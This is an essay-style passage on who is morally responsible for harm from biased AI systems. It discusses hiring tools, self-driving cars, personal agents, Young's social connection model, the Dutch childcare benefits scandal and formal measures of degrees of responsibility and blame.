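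Someone who already wants to discriminate might use AI to hide it. A manager who would never write "reject anyone over 50" could ask a hiring tool for "digital natives with lots of energy", or train it on the CVs of the youngest people in the office. The manager would be just as much to blame as someone who gave the order openly, but the discrimination would be much harder to prove. A manager who chose the same words without thinking about age would be careless at worst, although older applicants would lose the same interviews.

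### Sharing the cost among users

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that everyone who uses self-driving cars should share the cost of the accidents the cars cause, through a tax or compulsory insurance, even if nobody is to blame. They argue that it is a matter of luck which user's car causes an accident. If a thousand people own the same model and look after it properly, and one of the cars hits a pedestrian, its owner did nothing that the other 999 didn't do. All of them put other people at risk by using a car, so it seems fair for all of them to pay for the result.

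Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider making the unlucky owner pay for the whole accident. We already let luck affect how much we blame careless drivers. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks luck can affect blame only if the driver did something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that driving is never completely free of fault, because every driver knowingly puts others at some risk. If the slightest fault were enough for luck to matter, even the most careful driver would deserve severe blame for an accident. They find this absurd, so they reject the idea that luck affects blame and limit each user's responsibility to the general risk of using a car.

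Thoma points out that the argument from luck doesn't necessarily imply that users are responsible. Holding the company that sells the cars responsible would also avoid singling out an unlucky owner.

Part of the argument also applies to bias. If a thousand employers use the same hiring screen, luck partly determines which of them gets an application from a woman the screen wrongly rejects. It would be unfair to make that employer pay for all the harm while the others paid nothing.

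Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin defend self-driving cars on the ground that they would make everyone safer, but say it would be a major ethical problem if the cars increased the risk to an identifiable group. Imagine a city where ordinary cars kill 100 pedestrians a year, five of them wheelchair users. Self-driving cars reduce the total to 55, but they are bad at recognising wheelchairs and kill ten wheelchair users. Most people in the city are safer, but wheelchair users are in twice as much danger. Sharing the cost of the accidents would be fair to the cars' owners, but wheelchair users would still face the increased risk, which is unfair to them.

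Deciding whom to compensate for bias would also be difficult. A pedestrian knows that a car has hit them, but rejected applicants rarely know why they failed. In the earlier example of a hiring screen, 400,000 women failed and 10,000 of them would have passed a fair screen, but nobody can tell which 10,000. If a fund divided the full value of 10,000 lost opportunities equally among all the rejected women, each would receive a fortieth of the value of one opportunity. Most would receive money for something they hadn't lost, while the 10,000 who had lost an opportunity would get far too little.

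Insurance could also make users less careful. If every employer paid the same premium, none would save money by switching to a fairer screening system, and employers could keep discriminating while the fund paid for the harm. Insurers could reduce this risk by charging less to employers who test their systems and correct any bias they find.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal covers only cars that are well maintained and up to date, and it doesn't protect a manufacturer that knowingly sells a dangerous product. With similar limits, cost-sharing would suit cases like that of the deaf women, where the developer and the council were both careful and the people who lost care can be identified, but not cases where someone knows about a bias and could correct it.

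### Personal agents

The case for treating an AI system as its user's proxy is strongest for personal agents, which carry out tasks for one person and adapt to that person's wishes. Suppose Nadia gives the whole job of letting her flat to an agent. It reads the applications, answers questions and arranges viewings. Without it, she would have made all these choices herself. She sets its goals, benefits from what it does and can correct it. Schiavi's proposal that every agent should have a named human owner who answers for its actions seems to fit this case well.

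Suppose applicants with foreign names hardly ever get a viewing. This has at least three possible explanations, each with different consequences for Nadia.

| Why the agent passes over these applicants | Who is mainly to blame |
|---|---|
| Nadia told it to | Nadia, as if she had given the order to a human letting agent. The developer may share the blame if it could easily have made the agent refuse. |
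| It learned from her old messages, in which she answered people with English names first | Perhaps nobody at first, if she didn't realise she was doing this. Nadia is to blame if she finds out and does nothing. |
| The underlying model has the same bias for every landlord who uses it | The developer, if it knew about the bias or should have found it |

The second explanation shows why it isn't enough for an agent to be faithful to its user. A medical proxy's decisions are mainly about the patient's own life. Nadia's agent makes decisions that affect other people, so the better it imitates her habits, the more closely it repeats her unfairness to them. It may not even serve her well. In Thoma's account, designers who try to build a machine that acts on its users' behalf aim at the users' "considered and informed values", and Nadia might be horrified to learn what the agent had picked up from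 her old messages.

Under the third explanation, the agent is her proxy in most respects but not in this one, because the bias didn't come from her. She could look for the cause by giving the same applications to a new copy of the agent without her messages or instructions. If the new copy also passes over applicants with foreign names, the bias probably comes from the model. But she would first have to notice the bias, and she has less reason to read the applications herself when the agent handles everything.

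The developer could prevent some of this by making the agent refuse to sort applicants by race, whatever its user wants. Nadia might object that this is paternalistic, since the flat and the agent are both hers. Thoma answers a similar complaint about self-driving cars by arguing that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make. Nadia is entitled to decide how much rent to ask for and whether to accept pets, but not to turn people away because of their race, so by that standard the developer isn't being paternalistic.

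## Society at large

Nadia's old messages favoured people with English names, a preference many landlords share. An agent that learned from all their messages would learn it too. People often say that society is responsible for a bias this widespread. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "society".

### Three meanings of "society"

For the hospital score, "society" could mean everyone who takes part in the practices that gave Black patients less care. This includes employers who won't give staff time off for appointments, and doctors who take some patients' pain less seriously. It also includes the Black patients, who use the same hospitals and pay the same insurers as everyone else. Perhaps all these people should help change the practices, but it would be absurd to blame the patients for them.

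"Society" could also mean the public acting through the state. Unlike a scattered crowd, a state makes decisions, so we can blame it for bad ones. The paper *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that American voters were culpable as a political collective when they re-elected George W. Bush and so continued the Iraq war. But that doesn't make every American culpable, since many voted against him. An immigrant who works and pays taxes but has no vote takes part in society without belonging to the electorate.

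Finally, people sometimes use "society" to mean a group that has benefited from injustice. A white patient who got a nurse's help ahead of a sicker Black patient benefited from the score, but did nothing wrong and could not have known. Some philosophers think that innocent beneficiaries still owe the victims something, much as someone who inherits a stolen painting should give it back. If so, this argument applies only to those who gained, and not to the Black patients, who took part in the same health system and lost by it.

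### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the best-known account of what people owe when they merely take part in an unjust system. She used the example of Sandy, a mother who becomes homeless. Sandy needs a flat suitable for her children and close enough to her work, but she can't afford the rent and deposit. No landlord has mistreated her, and no law bars her from renting. Young called this structural injustice, which means unjust disadvantage that many people produce by acting within ordinary rules and institutions.

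We usually assign responsibility by looking for someone who meets the conditions for blame. Young called this the liability model, using "liability" to mean more than a duty to compensate for a loss. The model doesn't work well for Sandy, because no one person's action was enough to make her homeless. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) instead proposed a social connection model, in which people have obligations because they take part in the processes that produce injustice.

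The model grew out of the campaign against sweatshops. Many consumers felt responsible for the conditions of distant garment workers although, as *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) points out, they did nothing morally wrong by buying clothes. Young thought their feeling was justified. Shoppers help keep the industry going, so they should help change it, but they aren't to blame for it. No shopper can reform the industry alone, so they can only fulfil this responsibility together, for example by joining a campaign for better factory inspections.

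Almost everyone takes part in almost every large injustice, and nobody has time to fight them all. Young suggested four parameters people can use to decide what they should do. The table applies them to the hospital score.

| Parameter | Who it picks out | In the case of the hospital score |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Those most able to change the system | UnitedHealth, large hospital groups and health regulators |
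| Privilege | Those who benefit from the system and have resources to spare | Patients with good access to care, who could support reforms that cost them something |
| Interest | Those whom the system harms | Black patients, who know what kept them from getting care |
| Collective ability | Members of groups that can already act together | Doctors' associations, patient groups and the Society of Actuaries, which could judge scores by how well they find ill people |

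Young included the victims among those responsible, which may seem unfair because they already bear the harm, but she didn't mean that they should do most of the work. Reformers who never ask Black patients why they miss appointments might spend money on leaflets when the problem is the bus timetable. The patients' silence doesn't justify doing nothing, though, because someone who is seriously ill may have no energy to campaign.

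### Applying the model to AI

In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) apply Young's model to biased AI. They argue that AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, so correcting the algorithm is only part of the solution.

Some of the unfairness arises before anyone builds a system. In the United States, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and sickle cell anaemia mostly affects Black people. The two diseases are similarly severe, but cystic fibrosis gets 3.4 times as much research funding per patient. Developers need data and money, so they are more likely to build a tool for cystic fibrosis. Even if the tool worked equally well for every patient with the disease, it could still widen the gap between Black and white people's health, and testing its outputs would not reveal this.

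Lin and Chen also describe a study of knee pain by Emma Pierson and colleagues. Poorer patients and patients of colour often report more pain from arthritis than doctors would expect from their X-rays. Doctors grade these X-rays using decades-old guidelines based mostly on white British patients. Pierson's team trained a model on a diverse set of X-rays, using patients' reports of pain as the label instead of doctors' grades. The model accounted for much more of the difference in pain than the standard grades did, so the X-rays contained signs of physical damage that the guidelines missed.

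A doctor who followed those guidelines in good faith was not to blame for underestimating a patient's pain, but the profession as a whole could have revised them. Young's model fits this kind of failure best, because each person acted reasonably and an organised group had the power to do better.

The example also suggests a limit to the model. Pierson's team reduced the problem by choosing a different label, without wider social reform. The developer of the hospital score could also have changed its label, so it is responsible for that choice. However, a new label would not address the reasons Black patients received less care, and a much larger group is responsible for that unequal access.

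According to Lin and Chen, nearly everyone shares responsibility for AI bias, including people who only use AI services or leave decisions about them to others. Mühlhoff (2025) similarly argues in *The Ethics of AI* that people who use digital media are "inevitably and involuntarily complicit" in AI systems that discriminate, because their data keeps those systems running. Mühlhoff concludes that taking responsibility has to be a public and political effort. This is sensible, since one person who deletes an account changes very little. But "complicit" usually suggests guilt, and people who contribute a tiny amount without choosing to are not guilty of anything.

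### Objections to sharing responsibility so widely

The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that where all are guilty, nobody is. After the Second World War, many Germans who had done nothing wrong declared that all Germans were guilty. Arendt thought this sounded noble but helped those who had committed crimes, because it made them harder to single out. Similarly, if everyone is guilty of the harm done by a biased hiring tool, a manager who hid the tool's test results is no guiltier than a stranger who once posted a CV online.

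Young agreed with Arendt about guilt and built her model to avoid the problem. In her model, people who share responsibility for a structural injustice are not guilty of it, and those who commit particular wrongs remain to blame for them. Arendt also accepted that people can be politically responsible for what their community does without being guilty. Young differed mainly in basing this responsibility on taking part in an unjust process instead of on belonging to a nation.

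This answers the objection about guilt, but a duty that everyone shares can still go undone. If 10,000 people know that a benefits system is unfair, each may wait for someone else to complain. Young's parameters help a little by focusing on those with the most power. They don't specify exactly how much each person should do, one of the criticisms of her theory that Lin and Chen mention.

Martha Nussbaum objects to Young's claim that this kind of responsibility doesn't involve blame. If people have a duty to help change an unjust system this year and do nothing, then by next year they have failed in that duty and seem to deserve blame. If we never blame them, we excuse them indefinitely, and it is hard to see in what sense they had a duty.

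Young thought we could criticise people for doing too little without blaming them. Blame makes people defensive, and they put their effort into clearing their own names instead of working together. This is a good reason to be careful about expressing blame, but it doesn't show that nobody deserves it. Nussbaum seems to be right about people who had a definite task and the means to do it. A hospital manager who read about the biased score in 2019 and was still using it unchanged years later would be to blame. It is much harder to blame a nurse who did nothing about the score because she spent her free time campaigning for better housing, since everyone has to choose which injustices to work on.

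In practice, companies may also use society as an excuse. A developer could respond to complaints about its hiring tool by saying that sexism is everyone's problem and calling for a public conversation. Young's model doesn't support this excuse. As Lin and Chen explain, she meant it to add to the ordinary way of assigning blame, not to replace it, and the company's power means it should do more than most. But a company's lawyers could still misapply her model. A useful test is whether the company could have reduced the harm with a precaution it could afford. If so, it is to blame for the part it could have prevented, however sexist the rest of society is.

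Lin and Chen also worry that if the public leaves AI bias entirely to technology companies, a small group of people will decide what counts as fair for everyone else.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The state is easier to hold responsible when it builds and uses the biased system itself, as it did in the Netherlands. The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those with low incomes. In 2013 the tax authorities began using a "risk classification model" to find incorrect claims. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked:

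1. The tax authorities developed the model by comparing past claims that officials had classified as correct or incorrect.
2. The model gave each new claim points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and people who weren't received higher scores.
3. It approved low-scoring claims automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The authorities stopped paying these parents while they investigated.
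4. The official decided whether the claim was fraudulent, without being told why the score was high.

The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that sorting people by whether they are Dutch is sorting them by nationality, even if the model treats all foreigners alike. Amnesty's reply is convincing, because an employer who marked down every non-British applicant could hardly defend itself by saying that it treated French and Indian applicants the same.

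According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a recipient of foreign descent in 2018 were 5.74 times those for other recipients, down from 8.39 times in 2014. If the model had selected 1% of the other recipients in 2018, it would have selected about 5.5% of those of foreign descent. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the citizenship factor, because the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as income.

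Officials also discriminated, so switching off the model and relying on them would not have made the system fair. The corresponding figure for CAF, a team that investigated suspected organised fraud, was 16.10 in 2014. When 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals came under suspicion, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality.

Strict rules made the consequences much worse. A missing signature could be enough for the tax authorities to demand back everything a family had received. If they labelled parents as fraudsters and demanded more than €3,000, they automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parents pay in instalments. Poorer families owed the most because they had received the most. Some lost their homes, and some couples divorced. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason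 to accuse people whether or not the accusations were true. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. The resignation had little effect on Prime Minister Mark Rutte, whose party came first in the next election and who remained in office. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authorities. In a situation close to what Arendt feared, the journalist Jesse Frederik summed up the affair with a headline about tens of thousands of victims "but no perpetrators".

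It is less clear whether Dutch voters were to blame. Politicians had promised for years to be tough on benefit fraud, and the strict rules were public. But the authorities kept the model secret even from journalists and members of parliament, so voters could not have known about it. People without Dutch citizenship can't vote in national elections, so the parents whom the model scored worse because of their nationality had no say in choosing the government that used it.

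### Where compensation stands in 2026

The state, and therefore the taxpayer, has paid the compensation. Taxpayers can owe this money without being to blame, partly because the money that officials wrongly took from families went to the treasury. After a first check, each parent who qualified received €30,000. Officials then assessed each case in full. The government also told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it had cancelled debts to public bodies and paid off arrears on private debts. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all the applications, more than 69,000, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Parents recognised as victims had received €40,400 on average.

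Many families are still waiting for a final settlement. Figures given to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, show that nearly 14,000 parents had formally objected after the government rejected their claims. Others have asked for more money because their losses were larger. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to one by the end of 2027. But Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach at least 675.

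Money can't repair some of the harm. Child protection services took children away from some of the affected families. The government had promised to review all of these cases, but according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), it is not doing so for now. On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. A week later, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. Children from other affected families may now bring similar claims.

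The state also has a forward-looking responsibility to prevent this from happening again. In May 2026 a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### Public compensation funds

A public fund can help victims of bias without making them prove who was at fault. Few people can afford to sue a government or a large company, and some harms are nobody's fault. Deciding how much proof to ask for is difficult, as the Dutch scheme shows. The parents had already spent years trying to prove their innocence to officials who wouldn't tell them what they had supposedly done wrong. Another demanding process would have been cruel, so the government made the first payment quickly and with few checks.

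Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that comes to at least €600 million, which the ministry isn't asking them to repay. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about the problem, and this contributed to delays for the real victims. A smaller first payment might have attracted fewer mistaken claims, but it would have left some ruined families in debt for longer.

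Amnesty also criticised the scheme because its flat payment gives the same amount to parents whom the model selected partly because of their nationality and to those it selected for other reasons. Amnesty wanted separate compensation for discrimination. The extra money would matter less than the acknowledgement that the state had treated some people as suspects because they were foreign.

When a private company causes the harm and taxes are used to compensate the victims, the company keeps its profits while the public pays for its mistakes. A fund could avoid this by paying the victims first, so that they don't have to wait for a lawsuit, and then recovering the money from any company that had been careless. If nobody had been careless, as in the case of the deaf women, the money could come from taxes or from a levy on companies that sell and use such systems.

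### Whether the public should choose a fairness standard

Someone also has to decide what a fair system would be. When fairness measures conflict, as they do for tools like COMPAS, statistics can't determine which one to use. Lin and Chen therefore think members of the public should have a say, especially those the system is likely to affect.

One proposal is to use deliberative mini-publics, in which organisers choose a group of people who resemble the wider population, give them time and information, and ask them to discuss an issue and report their conclusions. Lin (2024), in *Law, Politics, and Responding to Injustice*, also proposes mini-publics as a way for people to act on their shared responsibility for structural injustice. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research organised two citizens' juries on AI. Over several days, the jurors considered whether a system should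 be more accurate or easier to explain, and their preferences depended on what the system was for. That question is about as technical as choosing between fairness measures, so there is some reason to think that ordinary people could make that choice too.

An obvious danger is that the majority will choose whatever suits it. If a jury of 24 mirrors a population in which one person in eight belongs to a minority, only three jurors will belong to it. The Dutch scandal is a warning, because toughness on benefit fraud was popular. In a later article, summarised in UConn's *Ting-An Lin*, Lin accepts that some ways of "democratizing AI" could reduce injustice while others might preserve unfair hierarchies.

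Organisers could reduce the danger by inviting more people from the groups most at risk, and by limiting the jury to options that anti-discrimination law allows. A jury could then decide how a court should balance the two kinds of error in a risk score, but it could not vote to add points to a person's score for being foreign. The officials who commission the system would still have to check that it met the jury's standard.

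## Whether responsibility can be shared, and in what proportions

Most biased systems could do harm only with the help of several parties. The hospital score kept sick patients out of a programme because a developer trained it to predict cost, hospitals bought it, and doctors mostly followed it. Many writers therefore think these parties share responsibility. Taddeo and Floridi (2018) argue in *How AI can be a force for good* that the effects of AI often result from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware. They call this distributed agency, and say that distributed responsibility comes with it.

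Writers who agree that responsibility can be shared can still disagree about the proportions. Karpova (2025), in *Algorithmic Authority and Moral Responsibility*, would match each party's responsibility to its ability to foresee risks and act on them. A developer may understand a system without knowing where customers will use it, while a regulator may have the power to ban the system but lack the technical knowledge to judge it. Floridi starts from the simpler rule that everyone involved is fully responsible unless there is a reason to make an exception.

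### Floridi's faultless responsibility

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) discusses harms caused by actions that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Alice and Bob may each intend their own action without intending what the two actions cause together. Someone who looks only for bad intentions will find none and conclude that nobody is responsible. Floridi therefore begins with the people or surroundings that were harmed, and asks whose behaviour would have to change to improve their situation.

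The method borrows an idea from neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer in training, a procedure called back propagation works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections that produced it. Floridi proposes doing something similar with groups of people:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it.
3. Treat each of them, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
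4. Correct the outcome, using laws, codes of conduct, incentives or social pressure.
5. Repeat these steps until the outcome is acceptable.

Two Dutch court cases show when to make an exception to the third step. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins two others, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily end the violation. Boats on the river Merwede could moor three abreast, but not four. In 1931 the court ruled that when a fourth boat tied up beside three others, only the fourth was responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to move.

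Like the first three boats, the patients whose insurance claims were used to train the hospital score were part of the cause of the harm but could do almost nothing about it. The developer and the hospitals are more like the cyclists, since either could have compared the scores with patients' health.

Floridi accepts that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they didn't intend. One reply is that some responsibility is unfair, but people have to bear it anyway. The other is that the aim is to prevent harm rather than to punish people for it, and people can adapt to a rule they know about in advance. For example, a cyclist who knows that all three will be fined has a reason to watch for a third rider.

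The rule could also make careful people too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, and a reckless third rider could force a careful one to drop out. Similarly, a careful hospital might give up a useful tool while a careless developer went on selling it. Floridi suggests holding reckless people responsible for their own recklessness as well, and sometimes adjusting each party's share according to how easily it could have avoided the harm.

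This works well as an account of forward-looking responsibility, because a party that expects to answer for the result has a reason to check for bias. It works less well as an account of blame. Suppose a junior analyst asks for a bias test and a director refuses to pay for it. Both helped to build the system, but they don't deserve equal blame. Floridi notes that a successful executive can challenge a boss's immoral policy more easily than a young employee can. Once we adjust the shares for differences like this, they depend mostly on people's abilities, and the result is close to Karpova's view.

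### Thoma's challenge

Thoma raises a different problem for sharing responsibility. Users and designers may have good reasons to want different designs, but a system can have only one. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to Accident 1 and save one person for certain, or send it to Accident 2 for a 50% chance of saving three, which saves 1.5 people on average.

A risk-neutral person always chooses the option with the higher average, while a risk-averse person will accept a lower average to avoid a bad result, for example by preferring a certain £100 to a 50% chance of £300. Thoma argues that being risk averse in a single emergency is neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 were only 34%, the average number saved there would still be slightly higher (1.02 people), but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person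 for certain.

If a designer settles 100 independent emergencies at once, always going to Accident 2 should save about 150 people instead of 100. It does worse only if fewer than 34 of the 100 attempts succeed, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening, well within Thoma's 0.5% limit. More people would almost certainly die under the cautious policy. But this depends on having enough cases. If each attempt had only a 34% chance of success, the designer would have to settle more than 30,000 emergencies before the risk of doing worse fell below 0.5%.

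Her other example involves a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

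These are not cases where users would all be better off if they coordinated. What happens in one emergency has no effect on the others, so a risk-averse coordinator who faces only one of them has no obvious reason to accept the designer's policy. Thoma's objection to shared responsibility then goes as follows:

1. If we are going to hold someone responsible for a choice, they can fairly ask that the choice be one they could justify from their own position.
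2. When a choice involves risk, users and designers can sometimes justify only different designs.
3. A system can follow only one of these designs.
4. So if we hold both responsible, we treat one of them unfairly.

If self-driving cars are cautious because their owners would be, total deaths will almost certainly be higher, and it seems unfair to hold the designers responsible for that total. It also seems unfair to hold the owners responsible if the cars are risk neutral and sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain. Thoma accepts that owners choose to use the car and may know how it will behave, but she thinks it is natural for them to resist responsibility for a feature that makes sense only as part of a public safety policy.

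Choosing one side also has drawbacks. If machines act for users, designers have to ignore the total effect of their decisions, and regulators have to accept more deaths than necessary. If machines act for designers or regulators, they will sometimes do things that thoughtful people in the users' position would reject. Companies and governments will also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, often on questions that reasonable people disagree about. Users may stop feeling responsible for their machines, or have to live with the results of choices they would never have made.

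One reply to the argument starts from the perspective of the people who need rescuing. Suppose four people are in danger, one at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2, and you are equally likely to be any of them. The cautious policy gives you a 25% chance of survival, and the gamble gives you 37.5%. A coordinator could accept the designer's policy because, before anyone knows where the accidents will be, it gives everyone a better chance. This narrows the disagreement but doesn't show that a coordinator who prefers to save one person for certain is being unreasonable.

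A better reply is that people can share responsibility for a harm without answering for the same thing. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* notes that we hold people responsible in several ways, such as criminal punishment, civil liability and damage to their careers. The paper suggests that the company that designed an unlawful weapon could compensate the victims, while the commander who used it loses the chance of promotion. Similarly, the designer of the rescue system could answer for the policy of taking gambles, and the local authority for deciding to use a system with that policy. Neither would have to defend a choice that only the other could justify. Thoma's objection is therefore strongest against the view that users and designers are both to blame for the design itself.

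### Whether the challenge applies to bias

Many biased designs cannot be justified from any position. If a designer and a doctor both kept using a score that they knew rated some patients as healthier than they really were, neither could object that we were judging them from the other's position, so they can share the blame.

Thoma's challenge is more serious when a design helps people overall but is worse for a minority. Suppose a hospital has to choose between two tools for detecting a serious disease. Of the 10,000 patients who have it, 1,000 belong to an ethnic minority.

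| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases missed in the majority | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 270 of 9,000 (3%) |
| Cases missed in the minority | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Total missed | 500 | 350 |

A designer who looks at the total number of missed cases has a good reason to choose Tool B, because it misses 150 fewer. A doctor treating a patient from the minority would find it hard to tell her that the hospital had chosen the tool more likely to miss her illness. If Tool B then misses her disease, it seems unfair to blame the doctor for a choice that only the total could justify.

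Sometimes the conflict arises only because the options are limited. If the hospital used Tool A for the minority and Tool B for everyone else, it would miss 320 cases, fewer than with either tool alone, and no group would be worse off. The hospital would have to record patients' ethnicity accurately and treat the groups differently, which some patients might object to. But a developer who never looked for such an option could not excuse the extra 30 missed cases in the minority by pointing to the better total.

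It is less clear how Thoma's challenge applies when fairness measures conflict, as they do for COMPAS. A judge deciding one case may want "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a regulator looking at thousands of cases may care more that innocent people in one group are wrongly flagged more often. But these views could easily be reversed, since a judge can worry about error rates, and COMPAS's own developer defended its scores by saying they meant the same for Black and white defendants. In the rescue example, people who value every life equally can still disagree because they face different numbers of cases, whereas people who disagree about COMPAS often have different ideas of fairness, whatever their role.

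The parties can also deal with this kind of disagreement beforehand. If the developer tells a court which measure its tool satisfies and which it fails, a court that buys the tool has accepted that choice and shares responsibility for it. If the developer hides the failure, it should take most of the blame. Defendants have no part in this agreement, so the court and the developer still owe them a justification for the choice of measure.

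### Why blame is not a fixed sum

When several people share responsibility for a harm, blaming one of them more doesn't make the others less to blame. Suppose two directors of a software company read a report showing that their hiring tool rejects women unfairly, and agree to hide it. Each deserves as much blame as a director who hid it alone, and would deserve no less if a third director joined them.

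Compensation has to be divided, because the loss is a fixed amount. If a woman lost £9,000 in wages, she should receive £9,000 whether two directors hid the report or three. Someone has to decide how much each wrongdoer pays, even if the law lets her collect the whole sum from one of them first. By contrast, every director can have a full duty to prevent further harm by making sure the tool is fixed, but they still need to agree who will do the work, or each may leave it to the others.

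Another person's involvement can indirectly reduce someone's blame. If a developer gives a hospital a convincing but false test report, the hospital is less to blame for using the tool because it had good reason to think the tool was fair, not because the developer's guilt leaves less blame for the hospital. If the hospital had known the report was false, both would be fully to blame.

### A formula for degrees of responsibility

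Even if blame has no fixed total, some people contribute more to a harm than others. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure how much each person contributes. A simple test for whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote changed the result, but it would be strange to conclude that none of them helped cause it.

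Chockler and Halpern instead ask how many other things would have had to change before the act became decisive. If the smallest number of changes is *k*, the degree of responsibility is:

1/(*k* + 1)

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides to make the result 6–5. Any remaining vote for the winner would then have been decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters scores 1. In a 1001–0 election, each voter scores 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser scores 0, because their vote did not help to cause the victory.

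These scores are not shares of a total. Eleven voters' scores of 1/6 add up to 11/6, and six voters' scores of 1 add up to 6. A court therefore can't use the formula to decide what percentage of a victim's compensation each party should pay.

Now suppose that a developer, a hospital and a regulator each check a biased system before anyone uses it. Any one of them could stop it, but all three carelessly approve it. Each failure is therefore already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each party scores 1. The other two parties' failures do not reduce a party's score.

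The scores would be different if the system needed fewer approvals.

| Approvals needed for release | Other approvals that would have to change | Degree of responsibility of each party |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 |

Adding another check dilutes responsibility if the developer can keep asking until somebody approves, but not if every check can stop the system. This is useful for deciding how organisations should arrange their checks, but it concerns causation rather than moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern themselves suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility".

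### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern measure this separately as the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear for their act, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

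The same method can show how much a developer may rely on other people's checks. Suppose the developer skips its own check, believing that there is a 30% chance that the system is biased and that the hospital and the regulator would each, independently, catch the bias 80% of the time. The chance that skipping the check will lead to harm is then 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2%, which gives a degree of blame of 0.012. If the developer should have known that the others would each catch the bias only 10% of the time, the degree of blame is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.24, roughly 20 times as high.

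Chockler and Halpern accept that we may need to calculate blame from what a person should have believed. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug may have a degree of blame of 0 if she had never heard of its side effects, but a much higher one if any competent doctor would have known about them. The formula can't determine what a competent doctor would know, so we have to answer the hardest question about negligence before using it. A low degree of blame may not excuse someone. A 1.2% chance of serious harm to thousands of patients could be inexcusable if the missing check would have cost £500.

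The formula also doesn't account for who had a duty to act. Suppose a student with access to the system could have run a test that revealed the bias and stopped the system, but spent the summer working on something else. The student's failure to run the test scores 1, the same as the regulator's failure, even though only the regulator was supposed to check the system. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers a more refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal or typical. This could help distinguish the regulator from the student, because regulators normally check systems and students rarely do. But it would not help if most regulators had stopped checking systems.

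The formula also doesn't account for differences in power. The developer may have had millions of records and a team of statisticians, while the hospital had one overworked analyst. If either could have stopped the system, both get a score of 1. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar problem, in which a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. Their formula gives both people the same score, although many of us would hold the first more responsible.

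Finally, Chockler and Halpern deliberately left intentions out of the formula. If two people's messages had the same effect on the chatbot Tay, the formula would assign both people the same degree of responsibility, even if one was trying to make Tay racist and the other was quoting a racist remark to criticise it.

### Porter's tracing principle

Porter starts from people's roles in the decision to use a machine. The engineers, regulators and users who delegate a task to it are its principals, and the machine is their proxy. If the machine causes harm, we can trace the harm back to every principal as if each had caused it personally, whether or not they foresaw it or could control the machine at the time.

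Porter bases this principle on three features of delegation: the principals start the task, the machine does it in place of a person, and the principals authorise it to do so. Someone who has a task done in their name is committed to answering for how it turns out. Starting something isn't enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when a ball knocks out a fielder.

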